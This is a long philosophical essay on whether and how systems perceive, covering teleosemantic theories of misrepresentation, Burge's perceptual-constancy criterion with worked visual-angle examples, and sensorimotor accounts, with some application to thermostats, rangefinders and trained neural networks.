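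This looks like an error, and no person assigned the magnets their job. But Dretske saw that we can describe that job in two ways. If the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-poor water, they misrepresent where it is. If their function is to indicate the direction of the surrounding magnetic field, they are working correctly, and the bacterium dies because the field no longer leads to safe water. Natural selection doesn't seem to settle which description is right, since the magnets helped the bacterium's ancestors find the right water *by* lining up with the field. The thermostat raised the same problem of whether it indicates the state of the strip or of the room.

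Giving the bacterium a second sense wouldn't help by itself. If it could also use fading light to tell that it was going down, we could say that its internal state has the function of indicating either a magnetic field or fading light. Dretske answered in 1986 that the animal must be able to learn any number of new signs of the same distant thing. The state would then have no fixed list of signs to represent, so it could only represent the thing itself. But many perceptual abilities are innate, and it seems wrong to deny that they can mislead an animal before it has learned anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske later seems to have dropped learning as a general requirement.

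### Food, or something small and dark

Millikan looks at what uses the state as well as what produces it. A beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive. Diving has helped beavers because the slaps corresponded to danger often enough, so a slap represents danger at that time and place. Many slaps can be false alarms and still represent danger, which is an advantage over views that require a slap to guarantee danger.

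The same reasoning applies inside an animal. A frog's eyes respond to small, dark, moving things, and its tongue shoots out at them. This helped the frog's ancestors only when the thing was food, so on Millikan's theory the state it produces in the frog's visual system represents food. For the bacterium, following the field helped only when it led to oxygen-poor water, so the magnets represent oxygen-poor water, and the bar magnet makes them misrepresent. Lack of oxygen doesn't cause the magnets to point in any direction, as *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* observes, but Millikan doesn't require it to.

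Neander takes the opposite approach. Collier writes in *Seeing Past Causes* that, for Neander, a state represents a feature if and only if the state has the function of being caused by that feature. The magnetic field turns the magnets and the lack of oxygen doesn't, so by this definition the magnets represent the field. The frog's state would be about something small, dark and moving, because its eyes respond to those features. Egan notes in *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science* that Neander limits her theory to simple states like these, which don't involve concepts.

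Critics have argued that Millikan's approach makes content too specific. A frog gets no benefit from eating an infected fly, so on her approach its state might represent uninfected food. Millikan answers that nothing reaching the frog's eyes carries information about infection, so its visual system can't have the function of producing states that correspond to uninfected food. Her answer is reasonable, but it makes content depend partly on what the senses can detect, which brings her view closer to Neander's.

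Paul Pietroski objects that Millikan's approach can get the content wrong altogether. He imagines colour-blind creatures called kimu, some of which acquire a mutation that makes them respond to red and enjoy it. Every morning these kimu climb a hill to look at the red sunrise, and so they avoid predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because it keeps them away from the predators. On Millikan's theory, they would then be seeing an absence of predators when they look at the sunrise. It is much more natural to say that they see something red, so Neander's approach seems better for describing what an animal perceives. Millikan's may still explain why perceiving it benefits the animal.

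Neander's definition still leaves part of the difficulty. Light from the fly causes the frog's state just as the fly does, so something has to explain why the state is about the fly and not the light. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* says this kind of indeterminacy is one of the main reasons people came to think the whole project might fail.

Real magnetotactic bacteria are more complicated than the example. The magnets turn the whole cell passively, like a compass needle, so it is doubtful that the cell contains a separate signal for the rest of it to use. *The identification and interpretation of fossil magnetotactic bacteria* (2008) explains that this turning lets the cell search for the right conditions along one line instead of in three dimensions. Many of these bacteria also respond to oxygen itself. According to the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Magnetic Misfits*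 (2006), those in the northern hemisphere had long been known to swim north in response to high oxygen in the laboratory, but researchers then found one in New England that swims south. Science News' *Polar-opposite bacteria swim south in the north* reported that the discovery cast doubt on the standard explanation of what magnetic swimming is for. If a state's content depends on its function, biologists would have to settle that function before anyone could say what the magnets represent.

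### The thermostat has a function too

A thermostat's function is to turn on the heating when the room is cold, because people designed it to do that. If a lamp warms the thermostat in a cold room, it fails to perform this function, so we can now say that it misrepresents the room as warm. Its function also settles a question that Dretske's definition of information left open, which is whether the thermostat represents the temperature of the room or of its strip. It represents the room's temperature, because that is what its makers wanted to control.

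If having the function of indicating something is enough for perceiving, then a thermostat perceives. One reply is that a thermostat's function depends on what people intended. Intentions are already about things, so a theory of how there can be representation at all can't rest on functions that depend on them. That is a good reason not to begin the theory with thermostats, but it doesn't show that a thermostat represents nothing. A map's meaning also comes from people, and a map can still represent a place wrongly.

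Some natural systems raise the same problem. The small bodies in a plant's cells that settle when its stem tilts presumably have a selected function. If someone grew the plant on a fast turntable, the bodies would settle outwards and the stem would grow in the wrong direction. We can call this misrepresenting which way is down, but Matthen still has a reason to deny that the plant perceives. Function can seemingly explain how a state can be wrong without explaining why being in that state is perceiving. Burge goes further and denies that biological function is sufficient even for representation. One of his reasons, as Springle (2019) explains in *Perception, Representation, Realism and Function*, is that an inaccurate state can help an animal survive and an accurate one can hinder it.

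The human sense of temperature is a possible example. Springle describes Kathleen Akins's argument that this sense registers how heat and cold are affecting the body, rather than measuring temperature accurately as a good thermometer would, and that it systematically exaggerates some changes. If it evolved to do this, the exaggeration isn't a malfunction. Someone with cold hands who finds lukewarm water hot may then be making no perceptual mistake, although she would be wrong about the water if she trusted the feeling.

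Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, raises a related problem. Objects might have no colours, even though our experiences consistently represent them as coloured. These experiences would be inaccurate, but nothing in us would have malfunctioned and nothing unusual would be causing them. Theories on which a state represents whatever it normally tracks have trouble allowing for this. A defender could answer that colour experience represents whatever property of surfaces it does track, which would be a reason to believe in colours, though perhaps not as we imagine them.

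Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin raise a more sweeping objection. They think that selected functions give an organism a way of responding to things but no content. Mann and Pain (2022), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, reply that Hutto and Myin are making two different demands, that content can be true or false and that it is intensional. Intensional content can present a thing under one description and not another, as when someone believes that a man is her cousin but not that he is Susan's husband. The examples of the lamp and the bar magnet suggest that functions can meet the first demand. The second is harder to meet, as the dispute over the magnets shows, but perception may not need to meet it as fully as belief does.

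### Selected, designed and trained

Artificial systems have no ancestors in the biological sense, but not all historical theories of function require natural selection. Dretske allowed functions that come from conditioning. Justin Garson has proposed that items can get functions from a process that keeps some and discards others, even if the items don't reproduce.

Training a neural network looks like a process of this kind. In a simple case, a program shows the network a picture that someone has labelled "tree", compares its output with the label, and adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the difference. After many pictures, the network has internal states that exist because they helped it produce the right labels. No engineer chose these states individually, so their functions don't come from a designer's plan the way a thermostat switch's function does. If a state that formed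 because it helped to label trees now responds to a picture of broccoli, it can reasonably count as mistaken.

It is less clear what the state is mistaken about. If the trees in the training pictures were always green, its function might be to indicate trees or only to indicate patches of green. Dretske's discussion of learning suggests how to find out. Water always contains oxygen atoms, so a child who has learned to respond to water might really be responding to oxygen. We can test this by showing her rust, which contains oxygen but isn't water. In the same way, we can show the network a bare tree and a green umbrella.

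This test doesn't settle exactly what the network's state represents. The network succeeded in training when it matched the labels, and a photograph of a very good plastic tree would also have been labeled "tree". So the state might have the function of indicating trees, pictures of trees, or whatever people would label as trees. If a robot instead learned to steer by not crashing into trees, its success depended on solid trees rather than on labels or pictures as such. An argument like Millikan's therefore gives a better reason to say that the robot's states represent the trees around it, or at least obstacles of about that size.

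The problem of error also affects research that tries to work out what a trained network's internal states stand for. In the dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, one speaker says that most of this work doesn't deal with misrepresentation. If a researcher decides that a state stands for whatever activates it, the state can never be wrong, for the same reason that Joan could not mistake a fox for a cat.

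If functions depend on history, two physically identical systems can differ in what they represent. A perfect duplicate of the trained robot, assembled by accident, would avoid trees just as well, but on these theories its states would have no functions and so could not be wrong about anything. Many people find this hard to believe. We also can't tell whether a system meets the criterion just by examining it and varying its inputs, because we have to know its history too. Good records often exist for a trained network, but for bacteria we have to reconstruct what happened to their ancestors.

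### Perceiving what you are disposed to act on

Dilworth wanted an account that could apply to machines without appealing to functions of this kind. He thought Dretske's later theory was useless for machines because it relied on evolutionary history. His own theory depends on whether the thing gives the system a disposition towards that thing.

The theory has an evolutionary rationale. An animal that can see a predator from a distance can run away, whereas one without senses can interact with the predator only when it is already being bitten. Dilworth requires a disposition rather than immediate action because a hunting animal may see its prey on the horizon and act only when the prey is close. A paralysed person can therefore perceive, since she still acquires dispositions even though she can't act on them, just as salt would be soluble on a planet with no water.

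Dilworth claims that these dispositions determine which link in a causal chain you perceive. A red apple, the light from it and a pattern on the retina all help cause what happens in your brain. But you acquire a disposition to reach for the apple, not for the light, so you perceive the apple. He makes the same point with the alarm that traps burglars in an art gallery. If its microphone instead controlled a noise-cancelling device, the system would perceive sounds rather than burglars, although the microphone would pick up the same input.

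This works well for the gallery but less well for simpler devices. Dilworth accepts that a furnace with a thermostat perceives the temperature of the room, because the furnace is disposed to change that temperature. But turning on the furnace warms the strip as well as the room, and the furnace stops when the strip is warm enough. Its behaviour therefore gives us little reason to choose between the room and the strip as the thing whose temperature it perceives. The bacterium needs to reach oxygen-poor water, but the magnetic field causes it to swim downwards, and the water plays no part in turning it. By Dilworth's definition, the bacterium doesn't perceive the water, and it perceives the field only if swimming along the field counts as interacting with it.

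Dilworth offers a compromise to readers who can't believe that a furnace perceives. He suggests that there might be two kinds of perception, a simple kind that consists in these dispositions and a more sophisticated kind in which a perceiver receives information and then decides what to do. This would make his claims about machines easier to accept, but it would leave the second kind unexplained.

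The theory's main weakness concerns error. Dilworth agrees that genuine perception in machines must allow for misperception. In one of his examples, the gallery's alarm becomes so sensitive that a buzzing fly makes it close the shutters and call the police. He says that the gallery misperceives the fly as a human intruder. In another, a furnace programmed to turn on at 70°F begins to let the room cool to 65°F first.

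But his definition doesn't imply this. The fly affects the microphone, and the gallery responds by shutting the fly in, so by the definition the gallery perceives the fly without error. Dilworth attributes the error to a change in how the system responds to its sensors, but the same change would be an improvement if the owner wanted to keep out flies. The alarm is in error only because it is meant to catch burglars, and the furnace only because it fails to keep the temperature its program sets. Dilworth could accept that designed functions make these cases errors, but then his account of misperception would depend on functions after all.

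## Perceptual constancy as the dividing line

Theories of function have trouble explaining why a state in a frog's visual system is about a fly and not about the light from it. Tyler Burge's answer in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) depends on perceptual constancy, the capacity to represent a property as the same even when the stimulus it produces varies. For example, a white wall looks white all over even when one end is in shadow and sends much less light to the eye.

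Burge defines perception as "objective sensory representation by the individual", a phrase Henry Taylor quotes from the book. A perception is a representation, so it can be accurate or inaccurate. It is objective if it is about something in the physical world rather than just about how the world is affecting the perceiver's senses. Burge calls forming such a state "objectification". Coliva (2012) explains in *Critical notice of Origins of Objectivity, Oxford, by Tyler Burge* that the perceiver's own body counts as part of the physical world. The words "by the individual" also require that the perception belong to the whole animal.

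Sensory registration falls short of perception. A state registers something if it varies reliably with that thing and has a function, and Burge thinks we can explain such a state completely without calling it accurate or inaccurate. We could say that an amoeba was wrong about where the light was, but we would learn nothing about the amoeba by saying so.

Burge writes at one point that constancies are necessary and sufficient for a sensory system to be a perceptual one. Gross, in *Perception and the Origins of Temporal Representation*, reads him slightly more cautiously, as saying that they are sufficient and probably necessary. A perceiver doesn't need a separate constancy for everything it perceives. Burge thinks an animal can perceive that something is happening *now*, for instance, because it has constancies for other things, such as colour. A perceiver doesn't need language either, and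 Schwarz, in *Review of Tyler Burge*, adds that it doesn't need to know what makes something the kind of object it is.

### One height, two angles

Suppose someone of height *S* stands at a distance *d*, with the observer's eye level with the middle of her body. The angle she fills at the eye is

θ = 2 arctan(*S* / 2*d*).

A woman 1.8 m tall fills about 20.4 degrees of an observer's visual field at 5 m and 10.3 degrees at 10 m. The angle has nearly halved, but she doesn't look as if she has shrunk to half her height.

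A child 0.9 m tall, standing 5 m away, also fills 10.3 degrees. The angle alone doesn't determine height, because anything whose height is 0.18 times its distance fills the same angle, such as an 18 cm doll at 1 m or an 18 m tree at 100 m. Psychologists call this the underdetermination problem, or an inverse problem, because the visual system has to work back from an effect to one of its many possible causes.

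Information about distance would solve the problem, since *S* = 2*d* tan(θ/2). The two eyes receive slightly different images, and the difference depends on how far away the object is. But those images are also proximal stimuli, and something else could have produced them, such as a 3D film. A constancy mechanism must therefore also favour some causes over others. Adams and Maher's *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception* gives the example of a square table, whose image changes shape as you walk around it. A table that kept changing shape could produce the same series of images, but such tables are rare, and the visual system works in a way that disregards them.

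Burge calls the regularities in this process "formation principles". The visual system doesn't contain a statement of these principles or reason from them. He compares it to the solar system, which moves according to Kepler's laws without representing them.

### White paper indoors, black paper in the sun

The amount of light a surface sends to the eye is roughly the illumination multiplied by the surface's reflectance, the proportion of light it reflects. White paper with a reflectance of 0.8 under 100 units of light sends 80 units. Black paper with a reflectance of 0.04 under 2,000 units also sends 80. A cell in the eye that responded only to the amount of light would respond to both papers in the same way. Gross points out that the black print of a newspaper read outdoors can reflect far more light than the white page does indoors, yet the print still looks black.

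Balthazar writes in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics* that the real problem is harder, because fog or tinted glass can also reduce the light on its way to the eye. The signal is then the product of three unknown quantities.

Other surfaces in view can help. If the two papers lie side by side under 100 units of light, the white paper sends 80 units and the black sends 4. Under 2,000 units, they send 1,600 and 80. The white paper sends twenty times as much light as the black in both cases. Some theories of colour constancy hold that the visual system treats the brightest surface in a scene as white, which would give the right answer both times.

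Such a mechanism would go wrong if the black paper were the only lit thing in view. Its 80 units would be the brightest signal, so the mechanism would treat the paper as white, with a reflectance of 0.8. White paper placed beside it in the same light would send 1,600 units, and the estimate for the black paper would drop to 0.8 × 80 ÷ 1,600, or 0.04. People make the same mistake. A black disc lit by a hidden spotlight can look white until someone holds white paper beside it. Burge distinguishes this kind of error from a malfunction, because the mechanism is working normally in unusual conditions.

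### What makes a frog snap

In 1959 and 1960, researchers found cells in the frog's retina that respond strongly to small, dark, moving spots, and nicknamed them "bug detectors". If those cells were almost solely responsible for feeding, a frog should snap at anything that casts a small enough spot on its retina.

Later experiments by David Ingle and others tested this by separating the size of the object from the size of its image. According to the summary that Adams and Maher quote, frogs usually didn't try to feed when a large object was far enough away to cast a small image, but did when a small object was close enough to cast a large one. Their feeding therefore followed the size of the object rather than the size of its image.

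Balthazar reports that certain cells in a toad's visual system respond to a long, thin object 1 cm high both when it fills 2 degrees of the toad's view and when it fills 32. By the formula above, the object is about 29 cm away in the first case and less than 2 cm away in the second. A 16 cm object at 29 cm would also fill about 32 degrees, but it would be too big for a toad to eat.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that a frog or toad just responds to the size of a spot. But they don't show that the animal represents the object as a certain size, because a mechanism that combined the spot's size with a measure of distance would produce the same behaviour whether or not its states could be accurate or inaccurate. Burge therefore needs a further argument to conclude from the behaviour that the animal represents size.

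### Which creatures make the cut

Burge counts frogs, fish and octopuses as perceivers because they have constancies, as Springle notes. He also includes many mammals and human infants. In later work, Burge calls perception the most primitive kind of representational state, and the simplest animals in which he finds it are certain arthropods, the group that contains insects and spiders. He counts bees as perceivers, and in one of his examples, a bee finds sugar water and returns for it at the same time the next day.

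Burge thinks the most reliable sign of perception is that an animal can tell the direction and distance of something without sampling one place after another. A frog does this when it aims its tongue at a fly. A salmon perceives with its eyes, but it finds its way home by sampling. It moves its head from side to side as it swims, compares the chemical traces in the water on each side, and heads for the stronger. It keeps to its course while the water around it changes, so in one sense it has a constancy for the direction of its breeding ground. But according to Gross, Burge doesn't count this as *perceptual* constancy, because we can explain it by how the sampling controls the salmon's swimming.

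Burge holds that smell and taste are not perceptual senses even in people. Coliva explains that Burge finds no constancies in them. He thinks that the chemical mixtures that reach the nose are too shapeless, and that the ones we taste are already in the mouth. Someone who smells smoke would then only register it, and would need a concept of smoke to represent it as something in the room. Aristotle asked what smelling adds to being affected, and on Burge's view it would not add perception.

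This is hard to believe, and the claim that smell lacks constancies may be false. In 2009, Asahina and colleagues described a circuit in fruit flies that helps keep the perception of an odour the same across concentrations. If smell does have constancies, Burge could count it as perception without changing his theory.

Burge's theory also allows that an animal could perceive even if its vision gave it information only about how light or dark something is, or what colour it is, and none about where it is. Matthen would presumably disagree, because he requires a perceiver to place things in a space that contains its own body. Burge does require some form of memory, because he thinks an animal must be able to use what it perceived a moment ago. Gross questions this too, on the grounds that a very simple animal might use a perception at the instant it has it, for example by closing its shell.

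### A rangefinder that works out height

A simple machine can also have something like size constancy. Suppose a device uses a camera to measure the angle θ that an object fills and a laser to measure its distance *d*, then calculates the object's size as *S* = 2*d* tan(θ/2). When our 1.8 m person stands 5 m away, the device measures 20.4 degrees and displays 1.8 m. When she moves back to 10 m, it measures 10.3 degrees and still displays 1.8 m.

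The device can go wrong too. If the laser bounces off a window 2 m away while the camera sees the person standing 10 m away behind it, the program uses the right angle with the wrong distance and displays 0.36 m, even though nothing is broken. The device normally gets the right answer because the laser usually reflects off the same object that fills the angle, but here it reflects off the window.

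Burge would probably say the rangefinder doesn't perceive, for the same reason he gives about the homing salmon. We can explain every number it displays by two measurements and a line of arithmetic, without saying that any of its states represents a person. He could add that the device isn't an individual with needs and activities of its own, but that would be a separate condition, and constancy would no longer be what rules the device out.

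Gross observes that this reply makes it trivial that perceptual constancies are sufficient for perception, since it counts a constancy as perceptual only when the mechanism behind it uses representations. Such constancies also can't settle disputed cases, because we would have to know whether a system represents anything before we could say whether its constancy was perceptual. Burge accepts this. He isn't trying to define representation in other terms, and he thinks the word is justified by its use in scientific explanations.

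Nerve cells might also produce human size constancy by doing arithmetic on an angle and a distance. Burge could answer that the rangefinder's problem is easier because its laser measures the distance, whereas our visual system has to favour one of many possible causes. But an engineer could replace the laser with a second camera and a program that estimates distance from the two images, using assumptions about what scenes are usually like. That device would have the same underdetermination problem as an eye. If it still doesn't perceive, something other than the difficulty of the problem must explain why. The same goes for trained vision models, in which researchers can measure constancy.

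### Does distance make a difference?

Adams and Maher doubt that constancies are enough for representation, even in animals. They compare the output of a constancy mechanism with shivering. Shivering has the function of indicating that the body's core temperature is too low, but it can happen when the temperature hasn't dropped, so it too can indicate something falsely. Burge would still say that shivering represents nothing. As they understand him, the difference is that shivering indicates a state of the animal's own body, whereas a constancy mechanism indicates something in the outside world.

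Adams and Maher ask why this should matter, and reconstruct an argument for Burge. On this argument, a mechanism with the function of indicating distant things can distinguish what depends on the perceiver from what does not. That is like distinguishing appearance from reality, and anything that can do so has states that are accurate or inaccurate. Adams and Maher reject the comparison with appearance and reality. The image on the retina is as real as the table that causes it, so a mechanism that responds to the table has only distinguished one real thing from another. Calling the image an appearance would mean that it presents the table as being some way, and Burge himself denies that retinal images represent anything.

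A defender could say instead that variation in the image is what matters. One reply is that a sphere has the same outline from every side, and nobody thinks we represent cubes but not spheres. That example seems weak, because the image of a sphere still grows as we approach it, and its brightness changes with the light. In any case, a perceiver could have a capacity to cope with variation without using it on every occasion.

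Their main point is harder to answer. Constancy gives us a good reason to mention the real size of objects when we explain a frog's behaviour, because the retinal image isn't the same size every time the frog snaps. To explain shivering, we need only mention body temperature. But an explanation can mention the object without treating the frog's state as accurate or inaccurate. If a shiver at the wrong time is merely a malfunction, something besides constancy has to make a snap at the wrong thing a mistake about the world.

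### How constant are the constancies?

Constancy in people is also far from perfect. On a motorway, the painted dashes between lanes look about a metre long in the distance and seem to stretch to about three metres as you reach them. Psychologists call this underconstancy, meaning that perception only partly corrects for changes in the retinal image.

Springle describes experiments that show how much the results depend on what the experimenter asks. V. R. Carlson reviewed the research in 1977 and separated three kinds of instruction. When people were asked what size or shape an object projected to the eye, their answers came close to the projected size or shape. When they were asked what size or shape the object appeared to be, they showed underconstancy or perfect constancy. When they were asked for its actual size or shape, they got it right or overcorrected.

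Carl Granrud found that distant objects looked smaller to both adults and children. Between the ages of 5 and 10, children learned to reason about the effect of distance, and only those who could do so gave different answers about how big an object looked and how big it was. Granrud concluded that size constancy at long distances comes from judgement, not perception.

Older experiments suggested that visual space contracts with distance. In 1902 Franz Hillebrand asked people to arrange black cords on a white table so that they looked parallel, and they set the cords wider apart at the far end. In 1913 Walter Blumenfeld found an even stronger effect with small lights in a dark alley. If people had full constancy, physically parallel cords would have looked parallel, and a long corridor wouldn't seem to narrow. In *On Perceptual Constancy*, Gary Hatfield argues that perception doesn't achieve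 full constancy and that we shouldn't describe it as aiming to.

Springle concludes from these findings that the spatial constancies are probably not what Burge thinks they are. If judgement supplies the correct answer, perception by itself doesn't separate the real size of a thing from its effect on the eye. This conclusion seems too strong, because our 1.8 m person doesn't look half as tall at 10 m as at 5 m, and we don't have to work that out. Even partial constancy takes vision well beyond the visual angle. But the findings make it harder to say what a visual state would have to match to be accurate. If everyone normally sees distant cords as closer together than they are, either normal vision is slightly inaccurate nearly all the time or it represents something other than physical distance.

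### Being able to put an error right

Adams and Maher base their second objection on underconstancy. They say that a system is answerable to a norm in its own right only if it can change its behaviour when it fails to meet the norm. If a window should be shut, someone else has to shut it, whereas Nat can comply when he tells himself to shut his mouth. A constancy mechanism is like the window, because it can't detect or correct its own underconstancy. If we call its output inaccurate, we are judging it by our standard. On their view, a system really represents something only if it can respond to its errors, though it needn't notice or correct every one.

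This needn't restrict perception to humans. Adams and Maher suggest that vervet monkeys may qualify. They give different alarm calls for different predators, and some evidence, which other researchers have questioned, indicates that adults punish infants for false alarms and reward correct ones. If so, a monkey's visual system could be part of a group that corrects mistakes.

The requirement is plausible for beliefs but less so for perceptions. Two lines may still look unequal after you measure them and find them equal, and it seems right to say that they look a way they aren't. Adams and Maher can answer that you, unlike your visual system, can correct your belief about the lines. But then an animal that saw a fly in the wrong place and couldn't find out would not have misperceived it, which is strange.

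The requirement also would not exclude many machines. We could give the rangefinder a second distance sensor and program it to measure again whenever the two readings differed. It would then change its behaviour in response to at least some of its errors. Adams and Maher could say that these results are errors by the designer's standards, not the device's. That may be true, but we would still have to explain where standards come from.

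### Patterns already in the light

Another criticism is that constancy may itself be a response to a proximal stimulus, only a more complicated one. In the example of the two papers, the amount of light changed but the ratio of 20 to 1 did not, so a creature might have constancy because it responds to a ratio already present at its retina. David Foster and Sérgio Nascimento showed in 1994 that ratios between the responses of the eye's colour receptors could in principle support colour constancy, at least for the relations between colours. If constancy works this way, Burge's line between perception and mere sensation would disappear, or would separate complicated responses from simple ones.

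In *Perceptual constancy*, Buccella (2020) holds that constancies let perceivers pick out what is unchanging in the world. She describes this as tracking stable relations, not as recovering properties that things have independently of any perceiver.

The ratio doesn't completely remove the underdetermination problem. White paper lying half in sunlight of 2,000 units and half in shade of 100 units reflects 1,600 units from one half and 80 from the other. That ratio is also 20 to 1, though the whole paper is white. A visual system that responded only to ratios would confuse a shadow with black paint. Ours usually doesn't, so it must also use something else, such as the shadow's blurred edge. But a critic can add the blurred edge to the description of the stimulus. However good the mechanism is, *some* pattern at the retina is enough to cause its output, even if we can describe that pattern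 only as a long list of alternatives.

The philosopher Peter Schulte tries to explain why the state doesn't represent such a list of patterns. His theory, which Balthazar sets out, builds on Neander's idea that a state represents what it has the function of being caused by. When toads' ancestors caught prey, a small, long object moving lengthwise was always present, but the retinal pattern varied with the prey's distance. So the state has the function of responding to the object. Schulte adds that a state represents the most natural of its normal causes, which is meant to rule out the list.

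This improves on a theory with functions alone, though it makes content depend on the details of evolution. Balthazar imagines a species whose visual system could cope with changes in lighting but whose ancestors always happened to live in the same light. The same kind of light pattern would then have accompanied the object every time, and the theory would give no reason to say that the visual system represents the object rather than the pattern. He calls this a minor complaint and thinks Schulte could adjust the theory to meet it. He also argues that the chemistry of coloured surfaces leaves the content indeterminate even when the lighting did vary. *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* (2019) objects that a core part of the theory is only a more restrictive version of Dretske's solution.

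Progress also depends on defining constancy precisely. *Perceptual constancy*, an overview by Jonathan Cohen, reports that textbooks usually describe it as stability in perceptual response. To apply that definition we must already know what perception is, but without the word "perceptual" it would cover far too much. A doorbell, for example, makes the same sound whether a finger or an elbow presses it, yet it has no constancy for visitors. Schulte (2021), in *The nature of perceptual constancies*, argues that the standard definitions are not clear and substantive enough to settle the dispute over Burge, and he builds a general account from a close study of standard examples.

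An account like this could remove the circularity that Gross noticed, but Burge might not like the result. If it defines constancy without mentioning representation, a rangefinder with two cameras may well meet the definition. If it does mention representation, we can't use it to tell which things perceive. A defender of the criterion should probably choose the first option and accept that such a machine has one thing that perceivers have, but deny that constancy alone is enough for perception.

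### What vision scientists are committed to

Burge's main argument for representation is that the best explanations in the science of perception require it. He relies on explanations of constancy, which he thinks describe how a system arrives at accurate or inaccurate states. He doesn't rely on scientists' use of the word "representation", since he thinks much of what they call representation is only registration.

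Springle replies that these explanations begin with an assumption about what vision is for. David Marr, whose work in the 1970s and early 1980s shaped the field, thought the purpose of vision was to produce a true description of what is there. Researchers in a newer tradition called active vision start from the idea that vision guides action. One of their surveillance systems, for example, keeps a camera pointed at a moving suspect without any information about what kind of thing it is following. Both approaches have been successful, so success alone can't show that vision's function is to describe the world accurately. One can reply that vision may guide action *by* describing the world, but Burge himself insists that usefulness and accuracy can each occur without the other.

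Michael Rescorla defends Burge by pointing to Bayesian models of perception, which treat the visual system as estimating the most probable cause of a stimulus. Springle answers that these models don't show what function the system has, and that Burge doesn't think perceptual systems literally make inferences.

The research on frogs and toads is an awkward case for Burge. Neander studied it closely and found that the scientists rarely discuss what a cell's activity means or represents, and more often discuss whether a response is appropriate. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin conclude that this science would still stand if frogs responded to features of the world without representing them. Springle instead says that perception does represent, but by giving the animal instructions. An instruction to snap is appropriate if snapping would meet the animal's need, and it is neither true nor false.

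That proposal fits a hungry frog well, but less so an animal that can use one state to guide many actions. A person who sees a chair can sit on it, walk round it or paint it, and all of these can go wrong in the same way if the chair is nearer than it looks. The simplest explanation is that she has the distance wrong. So Burge's argument seems stronger for animals that use one perception for many purposes than for the simplest animals on his list.

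*Burge's Defense of Perceptual Content*, by Ganson, Bronner and Kerr, contrasts the view that perceptions are essentially representations with the "relational" view, on which perceiving is by its nature a relation to things in the world. Someone who takes the relational view can accept everything scientists have discovered about constancy and still deny that perceptions are essentially representations. They can say that these discoveries explain how we come to stand in that relation.

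### Bacteria and plants again

Burge classes the responses of bacteria and plants as registration rather than perception. In the abstract of a 2017 talk, *Some Remarks on Perceptual Constancies*, he says that all animals and even plants share the capacity for functional registration, and that scientists explain it differently from perception.

Like the homing salmon, the bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient fails his test because it relies on comparing one reading with another. Its response to a steady level of sugar fades, which lets it keep responding to further increases and gives its behaviour a kind of stability while the stimulus changes. But nothing in this process distinguishes a strong, distant source from a weak, nearby one, whereas the frog's visual system does distinguish large things from small ones.

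A plant laid on its side is a slightly better candidate, because its stem ends up vertical from many different starting positions. As with the salmon, though, we can explain the steady result by the mechanism alone, here the small bodies that settle in the plant's cells. Gravity also acts directly on those bodies, so the plant doesn't need to work out a distant cause from an ambiguous signal.

A climbing plant that grows towards a pole would be a more serious challenge, and one could test it as Ingle tested frogs. A pole 2 cm wide at a distance of 20 cm fills about the same angle, 5.7 degrees, as a pole 4 cm wide at 40 cm. If the shoot's movements depended only on that angle, it would prepare to grip both poles the same way. If it prepared differently for these two poles, but the same way for 2 cm poles at both distances, and the experimenter had ruled out touch and chemical traces, the plant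 would have something like size constancy. Burge could still ask whether we need to mention accuracy to explain the plant's behaviour, but he would then have to say why we need to mention it to explain the frog's.

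## Acting in order to perceive

A 2 cm pole 20 cm from a climbing plant fills the same angle, seen from the plant, as a 4 cm pole 40 cm away. A viewer who moved 10 cm closer could tell them apart, because the nearer pole would then fill 11.4 degrees and the farther one only 7.6. Some philosophers and psychologists think that movement does more than supply extra information, and that a system perceives only if it can use the way its input changes as it moves.

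### Rules that link movement to sensation

The psychologist O'Regan and the philosopher Noë give the best-known version of this view in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness* (2001). They define sensorimotor contingencies as "the structure of the rules governing the sensory changes produced by various motor actions".

Some of these rules depend on the sense organ. If you turn your eyes to the left, everything in view shifts to the right, and if you close them, the view disappears. Neither movement affects what you hear, but turning your head changes the delay between a sound reaching one ear and reaching the other. Other rules depend on the object. When you walk round a jug, its handle goes out of sight and comes back. O'Regan and Noë think that the rules that depend on the sense organ make seeing different from hearing, and that the rules that depend on the object let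 us see its shape or colour.

O'Regan and Noë imagine engineers steering an underwater vessel around the wreck of the Titanic when a monster scrambles the control cable, and the screens and dials stop making sense. By pressing buttons and watching what changes, the engineers can still work out which signals come from the cameras and which levers move the vessel's arms. O'Regan and Noë argue that the brain is in a similar position, because nothing in a nerve impulse itself shows whether it came from the eye or the ear.

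One can draw three claims from this. The weakest is that moving around helps an animal to develop perception. A stronger claim is that perceiving requires practical knowledge of sensorimotor contingencies. Like knowing how to ride a bicycle, this is knowledge that few people could put into words. The strongest claim, which O'Regan and Noë accept, is that perceiving consists in exercising this knowledge. They hold that seeing is a way of exploring, and that you see a thing only while you are drawing on your knowledge of the rules that apply to it. Evidence for the weakest claim doesn't establish the others, just as the fact that most people need a teacher to learn to read doesn't show that reading consists in being taught.

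### Walking round a plate

Suppose a round plate stands upright in the middle of a room. From directly in front, its outline is a circle. As a viewer walks round it, the outline keeps its height but gets narrower. If the viewer has walked through an angle φ and isn't very close to the plate, then approximately

width / height = cos φ.

The ratio is 1 from the front, 0.87 at 30 degrees and 0.5 at 60 degrees. At 90 degrees the viewer sees only the edge.

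An oval plate half as wide as it is tall also has a width-to-height ratio of 0.5 when seen from the front, so a single glance may not distinguish it from a round plate seen at 60 degrees, but a short walk does. Moving 30 degrees towards the front of the round plate raises the ratio to 0.87, whereas moving 30 degrees to either side from in front of the oval plate lowers it to 0.43. For O'Regan and Noë, the visual quality of roundness is the whole set of such changes. They mention a patient, blind from birth until an operation, who was surprised by how much a coin changed shape when it turned.

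When a camera on a trolley circles the plate, its pictures fit the cosine rule whether or not anything uses them. To show that a robot had learned the rule, we would first check that it could predict the next outline from the current one and the command it was about to send to its wheels. It should also use its predictions. For example, if it couldn't tell whether a new plate was round or oval, it should move to a place from which the two would look different.

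We could then make the rule fail by turning the plate so that it always faces the robot. The outline would stay circular as the robot drove around the plate. A system that only classified pictures would not flag anything unusual, because round plates often look circular. But a robot that had learned the rule would treat the unchanging outline as a sign that the plate was turning.

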